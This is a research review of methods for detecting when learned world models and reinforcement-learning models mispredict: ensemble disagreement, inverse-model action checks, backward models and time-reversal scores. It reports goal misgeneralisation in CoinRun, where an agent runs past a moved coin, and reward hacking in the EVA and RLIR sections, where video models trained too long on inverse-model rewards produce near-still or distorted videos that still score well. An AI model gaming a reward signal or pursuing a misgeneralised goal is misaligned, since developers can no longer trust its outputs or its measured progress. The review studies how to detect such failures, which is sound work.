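These figures measure how well a score detects a change, whether or not the change causes harm. When Haider and colleagues altered the robots by only about 1%, even PEDM had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.58, but the agents' average reward fell by at most 1%. They consider it acceptable to miss such changes. Large changes can sometimes be detected without an ensemble. On the half-cheetah, simply measuring the distance from a new transition to the most similar recorded ones did as well as PEDM, with an AUROC of 0.93, but the same method reached only 0.65 on the pole task.

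Earlier results for classifiers were more encouraging. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on image, text and advertising data. Every method's estimates got worse as the distribution shift grew stronger, but deep ensembles did best on most measures. However, the study mainly judged the average of the members' probabilities, which can be good even when disagreement between members is a poor guide to error.

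Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several ensemble penalties in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They note that, in theory, the penalty should reflect how far the learned model is from the true dynamics. An agent with only recordings cannot calculate that distance, so developers substitute some measure of the ensemble's uncertainty. The results also depended on the number of models and on how many steps ahead the agent simulated. An automated search found settings that were very different from the usual ones and worked much better.

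### Would one larger model do as well?

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute to run as one of its members, and a developer could use that compute for a larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness to distribution shift. They also found that the diversity of the members contributed little to the quality of the uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution data, and was instead closely related to how much a larger network improved on a small one.

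If so, much of the disagreement between small networks marks inputs that are hard for networks of that size. This is a strong argument against training an ensemble just to get better probabilities, but a weaker one against using disagreement to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If a single classifier gives a scan a 60% probability of showing a tumour, that number doesn't indicate whether the scan is ambiguous or the classifier has seen too few like it.

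Haider and colleagues offer some evidence for ensembles of forward models. In one test where an outside force pushed the half-cheetah, they compared single networks with ensembles and got the best results from an ensemble whose members also estimated noise. They did not include a larger single network, though, so they don't answer Abe and colleagues' objection.

### When members share a blind spot

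The more basic objection is that members trained on the same data inherit the same gaps. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap in a world model for a simulated vehicle that steers around an obstacle. The training data contained only drives without collisions. It included many positions near the obstacle but little variety in steering there, because most other steering would have caused a crash. The model therefore learned to respond too weakly to steering where steering mattered most.

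Yu and colleagues then moved the steering step by step away from what the vehicle had done in the recordings. The ensemble's disagreement rose on average, but in some cases it fell over part of the range, even though the model increasingly underestimated the effect of the steering. They explain that when all the members underestimate this effect, their disagreement does not measure the error they share.

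They also prove a condition under which a detector must fail. Let d be the distance between a new action and a recorded one. Suppose the true outcome changes by at least m for each unit of d, the prediction changes by at most L, and m is greater than L. If the prediction for the recorded action had an error of ε₀, then

prediction error ≥ (m − L)d − ε₀

Suppose also that the warning score depends only on the predicted state, and changes by at most K for each unit of change in it. The score can then rise by at most KLd. If it started at a distance γ below the alarm threshold, there is no alarm as long as d is at most γ/(KL). With m = 1, L = 0.1, K = 1, γ = 0.2 and ε₀ = 0, the detector stays silent up to d = 2, where the error is at least 1.8. (All this applies only within the region where the limits on m and L hold.)

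A similar limit applies to ensembles. If no member's prediction changes by more than Ld, the difference between any two members' predictions can grow by at most 2Ld. In the example, 2Ld is 0.4, less than a quarter of the error.

To make errors easier to detect, Yu and colleagues add a training term that keeps the model responsive to actions in regions with plenty of data. They report that this improved detection in simulation and on a real robot, but do not claim that it makes predictions for unfamiliar actions accurate.

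Ensembles of language models can have the same problem. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), the outputs of several safety classifiers were so correlated that the ensemble performed much like a single classifier.

### The moved coin

The clearest failure comes from the video game CoinRun, where the agent runs past a coin that has been moved and continues to the right wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced this test as an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards.

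Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the agent could detect the change and ask for help. A second agent, trained on levels with a moved coin, acted as the mentor and chose the action whenever the first agent asked. Five of the rules for when to ask used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. Two others used an anomaly detector, applied to either the image or the agent's internal representation of it (the numbers the network computes from the image before choosing an action).

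Agents using any of the seven rules collected more coins than an agent that never asked for help. But an agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did better than those using the five uncertainty rules and about as well as those using the two anomaly detectors. The agents using the uncertainty rules mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin.

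The ensemble's failure to beat random asking, mentioned earlier, comes from a follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues that was still unpublished when Plaut described it. In it, the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked. Czempin and colleagues plotted average reward against how often each method asked for help, and compared each method with asking at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to have asked the longer a level went on. As Plaut notes, this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the request might come too late.

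Plaut suggests that the detectors missed the coin because the movement of a small yellow object is subtler than the changes researchers usually test. Trinh and colleagues had found evidence of a deeper problem. They trained two more systems on the levels with the moved coin to learn when to ask for help. The one given the image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the original agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges, where a coin often lay. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's representation did not include the coin.

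This would explain the ensemble's failure too. During training, running right earned the reward whether or not a network responded to the coin. If none of the members learned to respond to it, moving the coin would change none of their actions and so cause no disagreement. The members could also predict everything correctly, such as where a jump will land, because the mistake is in the goal they learned.

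The same concern applies to ensembles that save computation by sharing one large model. Mei and colleagues considered running several copies of a large video model impractical. Seo and colleagues instead train a single world model and add an ensemble of smaller networks that predict how the model's compressed representation of the scene will change. In their tests, including one in which a robot arm removes blocks from a Jenga tower, the ensemble's disagreement helped steer the robot away from unfamiliar failures. But all the members receive the same compressed representation, so none of them can respond to an object that the representation leaves out.

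### More varied members

If some agents had learned to pursue the coin and others the wall, their disagreement would have revealed the ambiguity as soon as the coin moved. Defenders of ensembles can therefore argue that the members were too similar. The usual ways of varying members may not fix this. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) measured the diversity of five-member image classifiers on a scale from 1, when all the members give the same answer, to 5, when all the answers differ. Giving the members different training settings produced a diversity of only 1.11 on slightly corrupted images. Members trained to disagree can differ much more, but their disagreement is useful only if it is larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

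More varied training data can also help. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents ran past the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. But to add such levels, developers have to know in advance that the coin might move, whereas an ensemble is supposed to help with changes they did not foresee.

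## Checking a predicted outcome by inferring the action behind it

The members of an ensemble all predict the next state from the current state and an action, so they can all make the same error. An inverse model infers which action would lead from the current state to the predicted one, and a user compares that action with the command. Both kinds of model can learn from the same recordings of states, actions and the states that followed.

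Suppose a robot's command moves the gripper 10 cm to the right and closes it, but the fruit is at 12 cm. A forward model biased toward predicting success generates an image of the gripper closed around the fruit at 12 cm. From this image, the inverse model infers a move of 12 cm. The warning score is the 2 cm difference between the inferred move and the commanded one. If the forward model had correctly generated an empty gripper at 10 cm, the inferred move would have been about 10 cm and the score close to zero.

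### Plausible and reachable

The reasoning behind the check comes from the rules of conditional probability. The probability that a robot takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′ can be written in two ways:

p(s′ | s, a) × p(a | s) = p(a | s, s′) × p(s′ | s)

Dividing both sides by p(a | s) gives

p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s) × p(a | s, s′) / p(a | s)

The denominator is the same for every possible outcome of a given action, so anyone comparing outcomes can ignore it:

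p(s′ | s, a) ∝ p(s′ | s) × p(a | s, s′)

Liu and colleagues call the first factor state plausibility, which is how likely the next state is when the action is unknown. They call the second action reachability, which is how likely it is that this particular action caused the change.

The table applies this to the off-target grasp, using invented numbers. In the robot's recordings, 90% of grasps end with a full gripper. Commands this far off target are very rare among the successful grasps and common among the failed ones.

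| Outcome | Plausibility | Reachability | Product | Probability given the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gripper | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 15% |
| Empty gripper | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 85% |

A forward model that did not use the command would assign a 90% probability to the gripper being full. Taking the command into account reduces that probability to 15%.

Most versions of the check measure only reachability, using the distance between the commanded and inferred actions instead of a probability. So a blurred image, or one in which a cup has vanished from the table, can pass if the arm is in the right place. The split is exact only if both factors describe the same behaviour. If plausibility comes from videos of people and reachability from recordings of robots, the product is an approximation, because people and robots choose different actions in the same situation.

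### Why inferring the action can be easier

A forward model of a kitchen has to predict every object in view. An inverse model has to output only a few numbers, and most of the scene is irrelevant to them. Liu and colleagues exploit this with a sparse inverse model, which learns a mask M that removes most features of both states before the network infers the action:

â = h(M ⊙ s, M ⊙ s′)

The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying each feature by its own entry in the mask, so a feature with an entry of zero has no effect. Using only the features an action affects is meant to help the model work even when the rest of the scene is unfamiliar.

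They calculate the size of the advantage for a simple case in which all relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian. The state has d_s numbers, the action has d_a, and the part of the state needed to infer the action has d_z. Both models learn by least squares from n recorded transitions. The forward model's average squared error, divided by the inverse model's, is then at least

[(d_s + d_a) / 2d_z × d_s / d_a] × [σ_s / (λσ_a)]² × [(n − 2d_z − 1) / (n − d_s − d_a − 1)]

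Here σ_s is the noise in the next state, σ_a is the noise that remains when inferring the action, and λ is the most an error in the action can grow when converted into an error in the state.

For example, if the state has 100 numbers, the action has 4, the relevant part has 6, and σ_s equals λσ_a, then the first bracket is about 217 and the second is 1. With 200 recorded transitions, the third is about 2, so the forward model's error is at least 426 times as large. With 110 transitions, this lower bound rises to about 4,200, because the forward model has barely enough data to estimate its 104 coefficients for each output. With 2,000, it falls to 227. If λσ_a is instead 25 times σ_s, the bound for 200 transitions is 0.7, which no longer guarantees any advantage.

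This comparison favours the inverse model in two ways. The inverse model is given the real next state, which the forward model has to predict. The formula also converts the inferred action back into a state using the true dynamics, which no robot has. So the ratio shows that it can be much easier to recover an action from a real transition than to predict the full outcome, but not that the inverse model works equally well on a generated image.

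Liu and colleagues tested the three brackets in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The inverse model inferred an action from a real transition, and they then executed that action in the simulator. The inverse model was more accurate than the forward model for every amount of training data, and the gap was largest when data were scarce. They trained both models with six objects in the world and tested them with up to 14. The forward model quickly got worse as they added objects, while the inverse model remained stable. The same happened when they added floor tiles that changed colour after every action. With little data, an inverse model without the mask was poor at recognising rarer actions such as toggling and swapping objects, but the sparse model, which uses the mask, still did well.

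### Using the check to choose training data

*World Action Verifier* starts from a proposed goal, so the inverse model does not receive the forward model's worst images. The network that proposes goals needs no record of the actions, so it can learn from ordinary video. This gives it far more footage than the forward model has and lets it suggest changes that rarely occur in robot data. At each step the network proposes several goals, each a state that the robot would reach after a series of actions, because prediction errors accumulate over longer periods. The robot carries out the actions with the largest mismatch, and both models then train on the result.

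In this order, the mismatch between the goal and the prediction can be large because the forward model is wrong, the inverse model inferred the wrong action, or no action could reach the goal.

Liu and colleagues compared the new method with choosing data at random and with choosing the actions whose outcomes were most uncertain. The uncertainty method followed earlier work that measured disagreement among several models. They also included an "oracle" that chose data using the forward model's true error, which is impossible in practice because the outcome isn't known in advance. In MiniGrid, each forward model first learned from 200 labelled transitions and then received 100 more in each of three rounds. The differences were clearest after the second round, when the new method and the oracle had the lowest prediction errors. The uncertainty method improved slowly at first. Most of the available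 data showed simple movement, and the new method was better at finding the rare interactions with objects.

The results were similar for six simulated robot tasks from the RoboMimic and ManiSkill collections, including lifting a can and poking a cube. Starting with 200 to 1,000 recorded attempts, the new method predicted the next 32 frames more accurately than the other practical methods, especially when it had little data. Overall, Liu and colleagues report that it needed about half as much data as existing methods. They also used 200 recorded attempts to adapt a model to scenes with new objects and interactions, and robots trained in the adapted model performed about 22% better.

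This is indirect evidence that the mismatch detects errors. A score can work for choosing data if it ranks bad predictions near the top of a list, even if it can't show whether any given prediction is safe to use. Data can also be useful for reasons other than the size of the current error. The most relevant result is that choosing data by mismatch worked about as well as the oracle, which chose by true error. But this result comes from small grid worlds, and the two methods may have performed similarly while choosing different data.

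### One network in both directions

*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) uses the mismatch to decide when to stop trusting a simulation. The simulation is meant to compare robot policies, which are programs that choose a robot's actions, without running each one on a real robot. Each policy instead acts inside a video world model. The policy receives the generated images and chooses its next actions, and the world model then generates the images that follow. Small errors accumulate, and eventually the video may no longer show what the policy's actions would really do.

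Their world model is a single network that handles both video and actions. It works as a forward model when it predicts hidden video from given actions, and as an inverse model when it infers hidden actions from given video. The check therefore needs no second model, unlike an ensemble. They trained the network on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table. Of the training examples, 80% were for the forward direction, 10% were for the inverse direction, and 10% had the network fill in one camera's view from another's.

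The robot acts in chunks of 16 actions, which last 1.6 seconds. After each chunk, the network infers the actions from the video it has just generated, and the score is the average distance between the commanded and inferred actions:

U = (1/16) × sum of ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖

If U exceeds a threshold, the simulation stops before further errors can affect the result. Anything the policy has not yet achieved counts as a failure. Tseng and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02 using 30 separate attempts, and it stopped about 5% of the simulations.

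They then compared success rates in the simulation with those of a real robot. The correlation was 0.929 with early stopping and 0.871 without it, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The next table shows the effect of different thresholds. The in-distribution task was the one in the training data. The out-of-distribution (OOD) task swapped the destinations of the rubbish and the utensils.

| Threshold | Simulations stopped | Correlation, in-distribution task | Correlation, OOD task |
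|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 0% | 0.956 | 0.853 |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.974 | 0.881 |
| 0.02 | 4.9% | 0.984 | 0.870 |
| 0.01 | 10.2% | 0.941 | 0.902 |

At the threshold Tseng and colleagues chose, early stopping raised the correlation by 0.028 on the in-distribution task and by 0.017 on the OOD task, although they write that it helped most on the OOD task. The strictest threshold helped more on the OOD task but worsened the in-distribution results, probably because it stopped many simulations that would have continued correctly.

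These figures come from only seven policies, four for the in-distribution task and three for the OOD one. Each policy has three success rates, for choosing the right object, lifting it and placing it, which gives 21 data points. If these were independent, a correlation of 0.871 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.70 to 0.95, which includes 0.929. The three rates for one policy are not independent, so the estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. However, comparing the same policies with and without stopping removes some of the noise. Pooling the three rates also raises the correlation. On the real robot, the rates averaged about 80%, 50% and 23%, so a simulator could get a fairly high correlation just by reflecting that placing is harder than lifting.

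Tseng and colleagues warn that U is not "a calibrated error probability". The network learned to infer actions from real video, but to calculate U it must infer them from generated video. Using one network in both directions adds another risk, because the shared weights could lead to mistakes that cancel out, as with the two translation programs that both swap "left" and "right".

### Choosing among candidate plans

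The same comparison can help a robot choose what to do. Some recent robot models, called world action models, generate a series of actions and a video of the expected result together, but the two do not always match. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the generated video shows a yogurt pot moving a long way, but the pot hardly moves when the robot carries out the actions.

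WISE generates four pairs of actions and video at each decision and carries out the actions with the highest total score. The score depends on whether the actions are smooth and within the robot's limits, how much progress the video shows towards the goal, and how consistent the actions are with the video. To measure consistency, a separate inverse model infers the robot's actions from the video, and WISE compares these with the generated actions. The consistency score is the average of two values, one for how closely the movements match and one for how often the two sets of actions agree about whether the gripper is open or closed. If the movements differ by half a standard deviation on average, the first value is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If the gripper states match at 28 of 32 steps, the second is 0.875, so the consistency score is about 0.74.

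On ten simulated RoboLab tasks, a robot using WISE succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 6% when it used the first plan the model generated. Choosing by consistency alone gave 16%, and choosing by progress alone gave 20%. Each method had only 50 attempts, so the improvement from consistency alone, from three successes to eight, could be chance. Over 2,000 attempts in the LIBERO simulator, WISE raised the success rate from 75.1% to 78.3%, but it beat the best competing method by only 0.9 points, about one standard error.

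Removing the consistency score would have changed 17% of the choices on RoboLab and 30% on LIBERO, but Ahmed and colleagues did not measure how often the robot would succeed with only the other two scores. Consistency's contribution to the robot's success therefore remains uncertain. WISE also took about 3.5 times as long to run as using a single plan.

### Training a model to pass the check

If a mismatch reveals a bad prediction, developers can also train the forward model to avoid mismatches. Ye, He and colleagues (2025) did this with world models of the video game Minecraft in *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training*. In their method, RLIR, the world model generates a 16-frame video from a list of actions. An inverse model then infers the actions from the video, and the world model's reward is the share of actions inferred correctly.

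One of Ye and colleagues' models improved from 0.70 to 0.81 on F1, a measure of how accurately the inverse model recovered the actions, where 1 is perfect. On real video the inverse model scored 0.87. They used an inverse model both to calculate the reward and to measure the improvement, so we would expect some increase even if the videos had not become more accurate. Other evidence suggests that the videos did become more accurate. The generated frames were closer to the real ones, and human judges preferred the retrained models when comparing a small sample of videos.

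Ye and colleagues attribute every mismatch to the world model because their inverse model is so accurate. Their own result for real video contradicts this, because the inverse model makes mistakes there too. Its F1 score on real video was 0.13 below perfect. On the world model's predictions, the score was 0.30 below perfect before training and 0.19 below after, so the shortfall on real video is about two thirds the size of the one that remained after training. The comparison is rough, because F1 cannot be split exactly into errors by each model. But it suggests that as the world model gets better at passing the check, a larger share of the remaining mismatches come from the inverse model and a smaller share are useful warnings.

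Agreement may also become less informative, because a model can raise its reward either by generating correct outcomes or by generating incorrect ones from which the inverse model still infers the right action. A developer who looks only at the reward cannot tell which is happening.

*Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EVA, a method for training video models that receive an instruction in words instead of a list of actions, and describes what can happen when training continues for too long. These models have no command to compare with the inferred action, so EVA rewards inferred actions that are smooth and stay within the robot's limits on speed and acceleration. This reward measures how easily a robot could perform the motion, not disagreement, but it depends on an inverse model in the same way.

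At first the training worked. Human judges found the robot's motion plausible in 91% of videos, up from 71%, and the average success rate on 21 simulated tasks rose from 45.8% to 52.3%. With further training, the model began to generate videos that earned high rewards but showed impossible contacts, a distorted robot or almost no movement. A nearly still robot could earn a high reward because its motion counted as smooth. Wang and colleagues limited how far the model could change and stopped training when results on separate checks of the videos no longer improved.

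Wang and colleagues also tested the result with a second inverse model, which had a different architecture and had played no part in training the video model. The success rate still rose by 6.2 points, compared with 6.5 for the original. This is good evidence that the video model had not merely learned to exploit one inverse model. Developers who train on inverse-model rewards could also keep a second inverse model for checking. However, Wang and colleagues trained both inverse models on the same demonstrations, so the two may share gaps.

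Tseng and colleagues did less to train away the mismatch. They trained their network in each direction on real recordings and never rewarded it for making the two directions agree on video it had generated. That may be one reason the mismatch was still useful afterwards.

### False alarms and blind spots

Even a good inverse model cannot recover an action that has no visible effect. If a robot pushes against a wall, a force of 5 newtons and a force of 10 may produce the same image. An inverse model that learned from both might infer 7.5, so the score would be high even though the predicted image was right. For the same reason, Ye and colleagues removed recordings in which nothing moved, because their inverse model could not process them. Starting from a goal avoids part of this problem. If the inferred force differs from the original but has the same effect, the forward model still predicts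 the goal, so there is no mismatch.

Wrong predictions that imply the right action are more worrying. In the example of the fruit at 12 cm, the forward model might generate an image in which the gripper stops at 10 cm, as commanded, and the fruit has moved there too. The inverse model would correctly infer a move of 10 cm, so the check would not flag the error, even though the real gripper would miss the fruit. In another of Ahmed and colleagues' examples, the model predicts that a banana will stay next to the gripper, but the real attempt pushes it away. The arm could move in the same way in the prediction and the real attempt.

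A sparse inverse model makes this blind spot larger by design, because errors in the features that its mask removes don't affect the inferred action. In the calculation above, the inverse model uses only 6 of the state's 100 numbers, so the forward model could get the other 94 completely wrong without changing the score. An inverse model that uses the whole image can detect more errors. In a Minecraft video of a player chopping at a tree, Ye and colleagues erased the cracks in the trunk. Their inverse model then inferred that the player was also moving backwards, and this mismatch revealed the error.

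*World Action Verifier* is less exposed to this problem because it ends by comparing states, so an error anywhere in the scene can increase the distance between the forward model's prediction and the goal. But the goal is only a guess about the rest of the scene. If a ball could roll left or right and the proposed goal has it on the left, a reasonable prediction with the ball on the right looks like an error.

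This limits how well the check works for the failures described at the start of this report, in which the arm's motion is roughly right but the physical result is wrong. In Tseng and colleagues' tests, when the real robot failed to lift an object, the simulated attempt ended the same way 80% of the time. When the real robot lifted the object but failed to place it, the simulated attempt ended the same way only 31% of the time. Many things could cause that difference, but we would expect it from a check that measures the robot's movement better than it measures what happens to the object.

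### When the inverse model is out of its depth

The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that the errors of inverse models accumulate at the edges of the training data, where forward models most need reliable supervision. If an inverse model was trained on real images, generated ones may also be unlike its training data. A large mismatch could then mean that the generated image is wrong, or that the inverse model has inferred the wrong action from a correct image.

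Apon, Hasan and Rahman (2026), in *Was the Model Given the Right Action?*, ran into this problem when they examined a world model that predicts what a moving robot's camera will see. They trained an inverse model to estimate the robot's motion from pairs of frames and required it to pass three tests on real images. It passed two but failed the test for forward motion in all three attempts. For each 1 m increase in the true distance, its estimate had to increase by at least 0.8 m, but it increased by only about 0.7 m at best. The distances in the data hardly varied, which may have made the test impossible to pass.

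On generated frames, the inverse model's estimates of forward motion were 0.35 m less accurate than on real ones. Apon and colleagues found that the world model's image compression accounted for only 0.008 m of this difference. The rest could come from errors in the world model, the inverse model or both, and they could not separate the two. They also tried matching visual features between frames, a method that does not need a learned model of motion. This offered little help because it worked on at most 17% of generated pairs, compared with 83% of real pairs.

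The inverse model was more useful for comparing two sets of generated videos. Apon and colleagues had found that the world model's published code prepared the robot's actions differently for testing than for training, and they generated videos with both the original and the corrected actions. With the corrected actions, the path inferred from the videos was on average 1.39 m closer to the robot's real path. Since the inverse model interpreted generated frames in both cases, its errors are less likely to explain the difference.

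The mistake in the code is another possible cause of a mismatch. A forward model can faithfully follow the action it receives and still appear wrong if the software altered the command before it reached the model. Here the numbers the model received were correct for the first prediction in each series and wrong after that, so a single-step test would have missed the mistake. Correcting them reduced the average difference between the predicted and real images by 42%, without any retraining. The code had three separate faults in how it represented the robot's motion, and correcting only one of them, a missing offset, made the predictions worse.

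## Checking a prediction by running time backwards

An inverse model infers only the action, so it can miss errors in the rest of the scene, such as a wrong predicted position for the fruit. A backward model can expose these errors because it reconstructs the whole previous state, including where the fruit lay before the grasp.

A backward model checks more of the scene than an inverse model does, but it has to predict every object, so it lacks the inverse model's advantage of outputting only a few numbers. It also learns from the same recordings as the forward model, so the two may have the same gaps in what they have learned.

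### Keeping the predictions that lead back to the start

*Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (Lyu, Li and Lu, 2022) applies this idea to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. A forward model can add generated examples to this set, but inaccurate examples can make the agent worse. The paper's method, CABI, starts from a recorded state s and an action a. The forward model predicts the next state ŝ′, and the backward model uses ŝ′ and a to predict the state before it, s̃. The score is the distance ‖s − s̃‖.

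CABI ranks each batch of predictions by this score and keeps the lowest-scoring 20%. Lyu and colleagues chose a fixed share because a fixed threshold would need careful tuning for every data set. The drawback is that CABI always keeps a fifth of the batch, however good or bad the predictions are. CABI also works in the other direction, with the backward model starting from a recorded next state and the forward model checking the result.

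Lyu and colleagues illustrate the check with a toy task called RiskWorld, a square 3 units wide with a circular danger zone of radius 0.5 in the middle. An agent starts near the bottom-left corner and earns a reward near the top-right one. If it enters the danger zone, it loses 3 points and the attempt ends. They recorded 10,000 steps of random movement and trained the models on them. Because attempts ended at the danger zone, the recordings contained no moves that started inside it.

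They then generated 10,000 transitions with each method and plotted the states. The forward model put many of them in the danger zone. The backward model did the same and also put many outside the square, where the agent cannot go. When the two models checked each other, the plot showed no states in either region.

The states outside the square were certainly errors, but those in the danger zone may not have been, because an agent just outside the circle really does enter it when it moves towards the middle. RiskWorld therefore shows that the filter removes unfamiliar states, some of which the model may have predicted correctly.

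Lyu and colleagues measured prediction error on Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated robotic hand hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. They applied the filter to recorded transitions, which include the real next state, and calculated the squared error of the predicted state and reward. The table shows five of the 12 data sets. The "human" recordings come from people, the "expert" ones come from a well-trained agent, and the "cloned" ones come half from people and half from a program that imitates them.

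| Recordings | Forward error, all predictions | Forward error, 20% kept | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, cloned | 24.7 | 0.05 | 99.8% |
| Hammer, cloned | 1,330.8 | 72.3 | 95% |
| Pen, human | 195.0 | 107.5 | 45% |
| Pen, cloned | 837.5 | 751.5 | 10% |
| Hammer, expert | 601.1 | 557.2 | 7% |

The filter reduced the error on all 12 data sets, by more than 90% on three but by less than 25% on six. The most striking case was a separate measurement on the expert hammer recordings, where the filter reduced the average disagreement from 6,135 to about 1 but hardly changed the true error. Some of the drop in disagreement is automatic, because the filter selects predictions with low disagreement. But the nearly unchanged error suggests that the backward model could return almost exactly to the start from predictions that were nearly as wrong as the rest.

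The filter still helped agents learn. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100, an agent's scores on the 12 Adroit data sets totaled 476.7 with the recordings alone, 529.2 with unfiltered predictions added, and 607.0 with filtered ones. In one task with a simulated hopping robot, adding every prediction reduced the agent's score from 99.5 to 3.1. Adding only the best 20% avoided that drop, but the resulting score of 100.4 was barely higher than the score without any predictions.

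Lyu and colleagues also tried keeping the 20% of predictions on which an ensemble had the smallest variance. CABI scored higher on all four tasks, for example 54.7 against 40.4 on the cloned pen recordings. They explain that the members of an ensemble learn from the same data and can all be wrong together. But CABI's forward and backward models also learn from the same data, so this can't be the whole explanation. The comparison may also have favoured CABI, because Lyu and colleagues searched for a good ratio of real to generated data for each task and reused it for the competing methods.

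### Friction, contact and time symmetry

Cheng, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Look Beneath the Surface*, turned a similar comparison into a reliability score. Their model first compresses the state and action into two sets of numbers, z_s and z_a. A forward model f predicts how z_s will change, and a backward model g predicts the change that would undo it. With Δ for the change that f predicts, the score is

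‖Δ + g(z_s + Δ, z_a)‖²

If f predicts a change of +2 and g, starting from the result, predicts −2, the score is zero. If g predicts −1.5 instead, the score is 0.25. Cheng and colleagues use the score to filter slightly altered copies of recorded states. They keep a copy if its score is no higher than the median score of the recordings, or the 70th percentile in some experiments. They also penalise the agent for choosing actions with high scores.

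CABI trains its two models separately. Cheng and colleagues instead train f and g to keep this score low, which increases the risk that the two models will learn to undo each other's mistakes. Other parts of the training tie both models to the recorded changes, but this protection weakens far from the recorded data, where a warning matters most.

With 10,000 recorded transitions of a simulated walking robot instead of a million, their agent scored 102.2 and the best competitor scored 72.1. This result is for the complete method, which also gives the agent the compressed representation, so it is only weak evidence that the time-reversal score tracks prediction error.

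The score takes its name from time-reversal symmetry in physics. If a system loses no energy, a film of it played backwards shows motion that is also physically possible. *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning* (Barkley, Zhang and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) gives the example of a lunar lander that fires its engine to slow its descent. In reverse, the lander speeds up as it climbs, and the same engine could produce that motion.

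Friction and hard contact break this symmetry. A box sliding across a floor stops, but a box at rest does not start sliding by itself. If the lander slams into the ground and stays there, the reversed film shows a motionless craft leaping into the air.

Barkley and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding a reversed copy of every transition to an agent's training data. The agent then needed half as many steps to learn to swing up a pole on a frictionless cart. It needed twice as many to learn to make a two-legged robot stand, which involves many falls, and it never solved the running task. The effect of friction was less clear. Even with friction 2,000 times stronger than normal, an agent learning the pole task from images needed about 37% fewer steps with the reversed data. They suggest that its network could not estimate velocities accurately enough to detect that the reversed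 motion was impossible.

Cheng and colleagues deal with friction by training the backward model on recordings to predict the previous state from the next state and the action that led there. The reversed motion doesn't need to be physically possible, so the model can learn that a box now at rest was sliding a moment ago. They describe this weaker property as "almost universally held".

However, friction and contact can also destroy the information a backward model needs. Suppose a raised edge stops a rolling piece of fruit. The fruit ends up at rest against the edge whether it was rolling quickly from 15 cm away or slowly from 5 cm away a moment earlier. No backward model can recover which happened, so a correct forward prediction can get a bad score, and CABI can raise the same false alarm.

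### How ACTI compares the two directions

A backward model makes errors of its own, so it is worth adding only if it detects something that a forward model misses. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew tested this in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. Their detector, ACTI, scores each transition after the agent has acted, so it can compare both models' predictions with states that the agent observed.

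The forward model predicts the state s_{t+1} from s_t and the action a_t, and the backward model predicts s_t from s_{t+1} and a_t. Both learn from normal runs. ACTI treats their errors as Gaussian, with a spread estimated from normal data, and so converts each error into a likelihood, q_f for the forward model and q_r for the backward one. A large error gives a low likelihood. The contrast between the two is

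i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

The contrast is meant to prevent false alarms on transitions that are always hard to predict. When a walking robot's foot hits the ground, for example, a forward model may make a large error although nothing is wrong. If the backward model predicts the same moment equally badly, subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes the shared difficulty.

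For a single number with a standard deviation of 1, the log-likelihood is −e²/2 plus a constant, where e is the error. If both errors are 3, the contrast is −4.5 + 4.5 = 0, because the backward error cancels the large forward error. If the forward error is 3 and the backward error is 1, the contrast is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4. But the subtraction can also hide a real fault that increases both errors equally.

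ACTI then compares the contrast with its normal value at that point in a run:

z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the contrast at step t in normal runs. A very small minimum for σ prevents division by zero. If the contrast at step 300 is normally −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of −4 gives a z of 6. z uses the absolute value because faults can raise or lower the contrast. In tests on a simplified version of the video game Breakout, the contrast had an AUROC of 0.491 with its original sign and 0.548 with the sign reversed, but its absolute distance from normal reached 0.922.

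The final score is the average of z over the last 20 steps, so one odd transition has little effect, but a fault must last a few steps before the score rises much.

### Comparing faulty runs with clean ones

Mittag and colleagues tested ACTI and 14 other detectors in six simulated environments: a lunar lander, a two-link pendulum, three running robots (a half-cheetah, an ant and a humanoid) and Breakout. They trained ten agents separately in each environment. For every agent they used 30 normal runs to train the detectors, 20 to measure the normal scores at each step, 20 to set alarm thresholds and 20 for testing.

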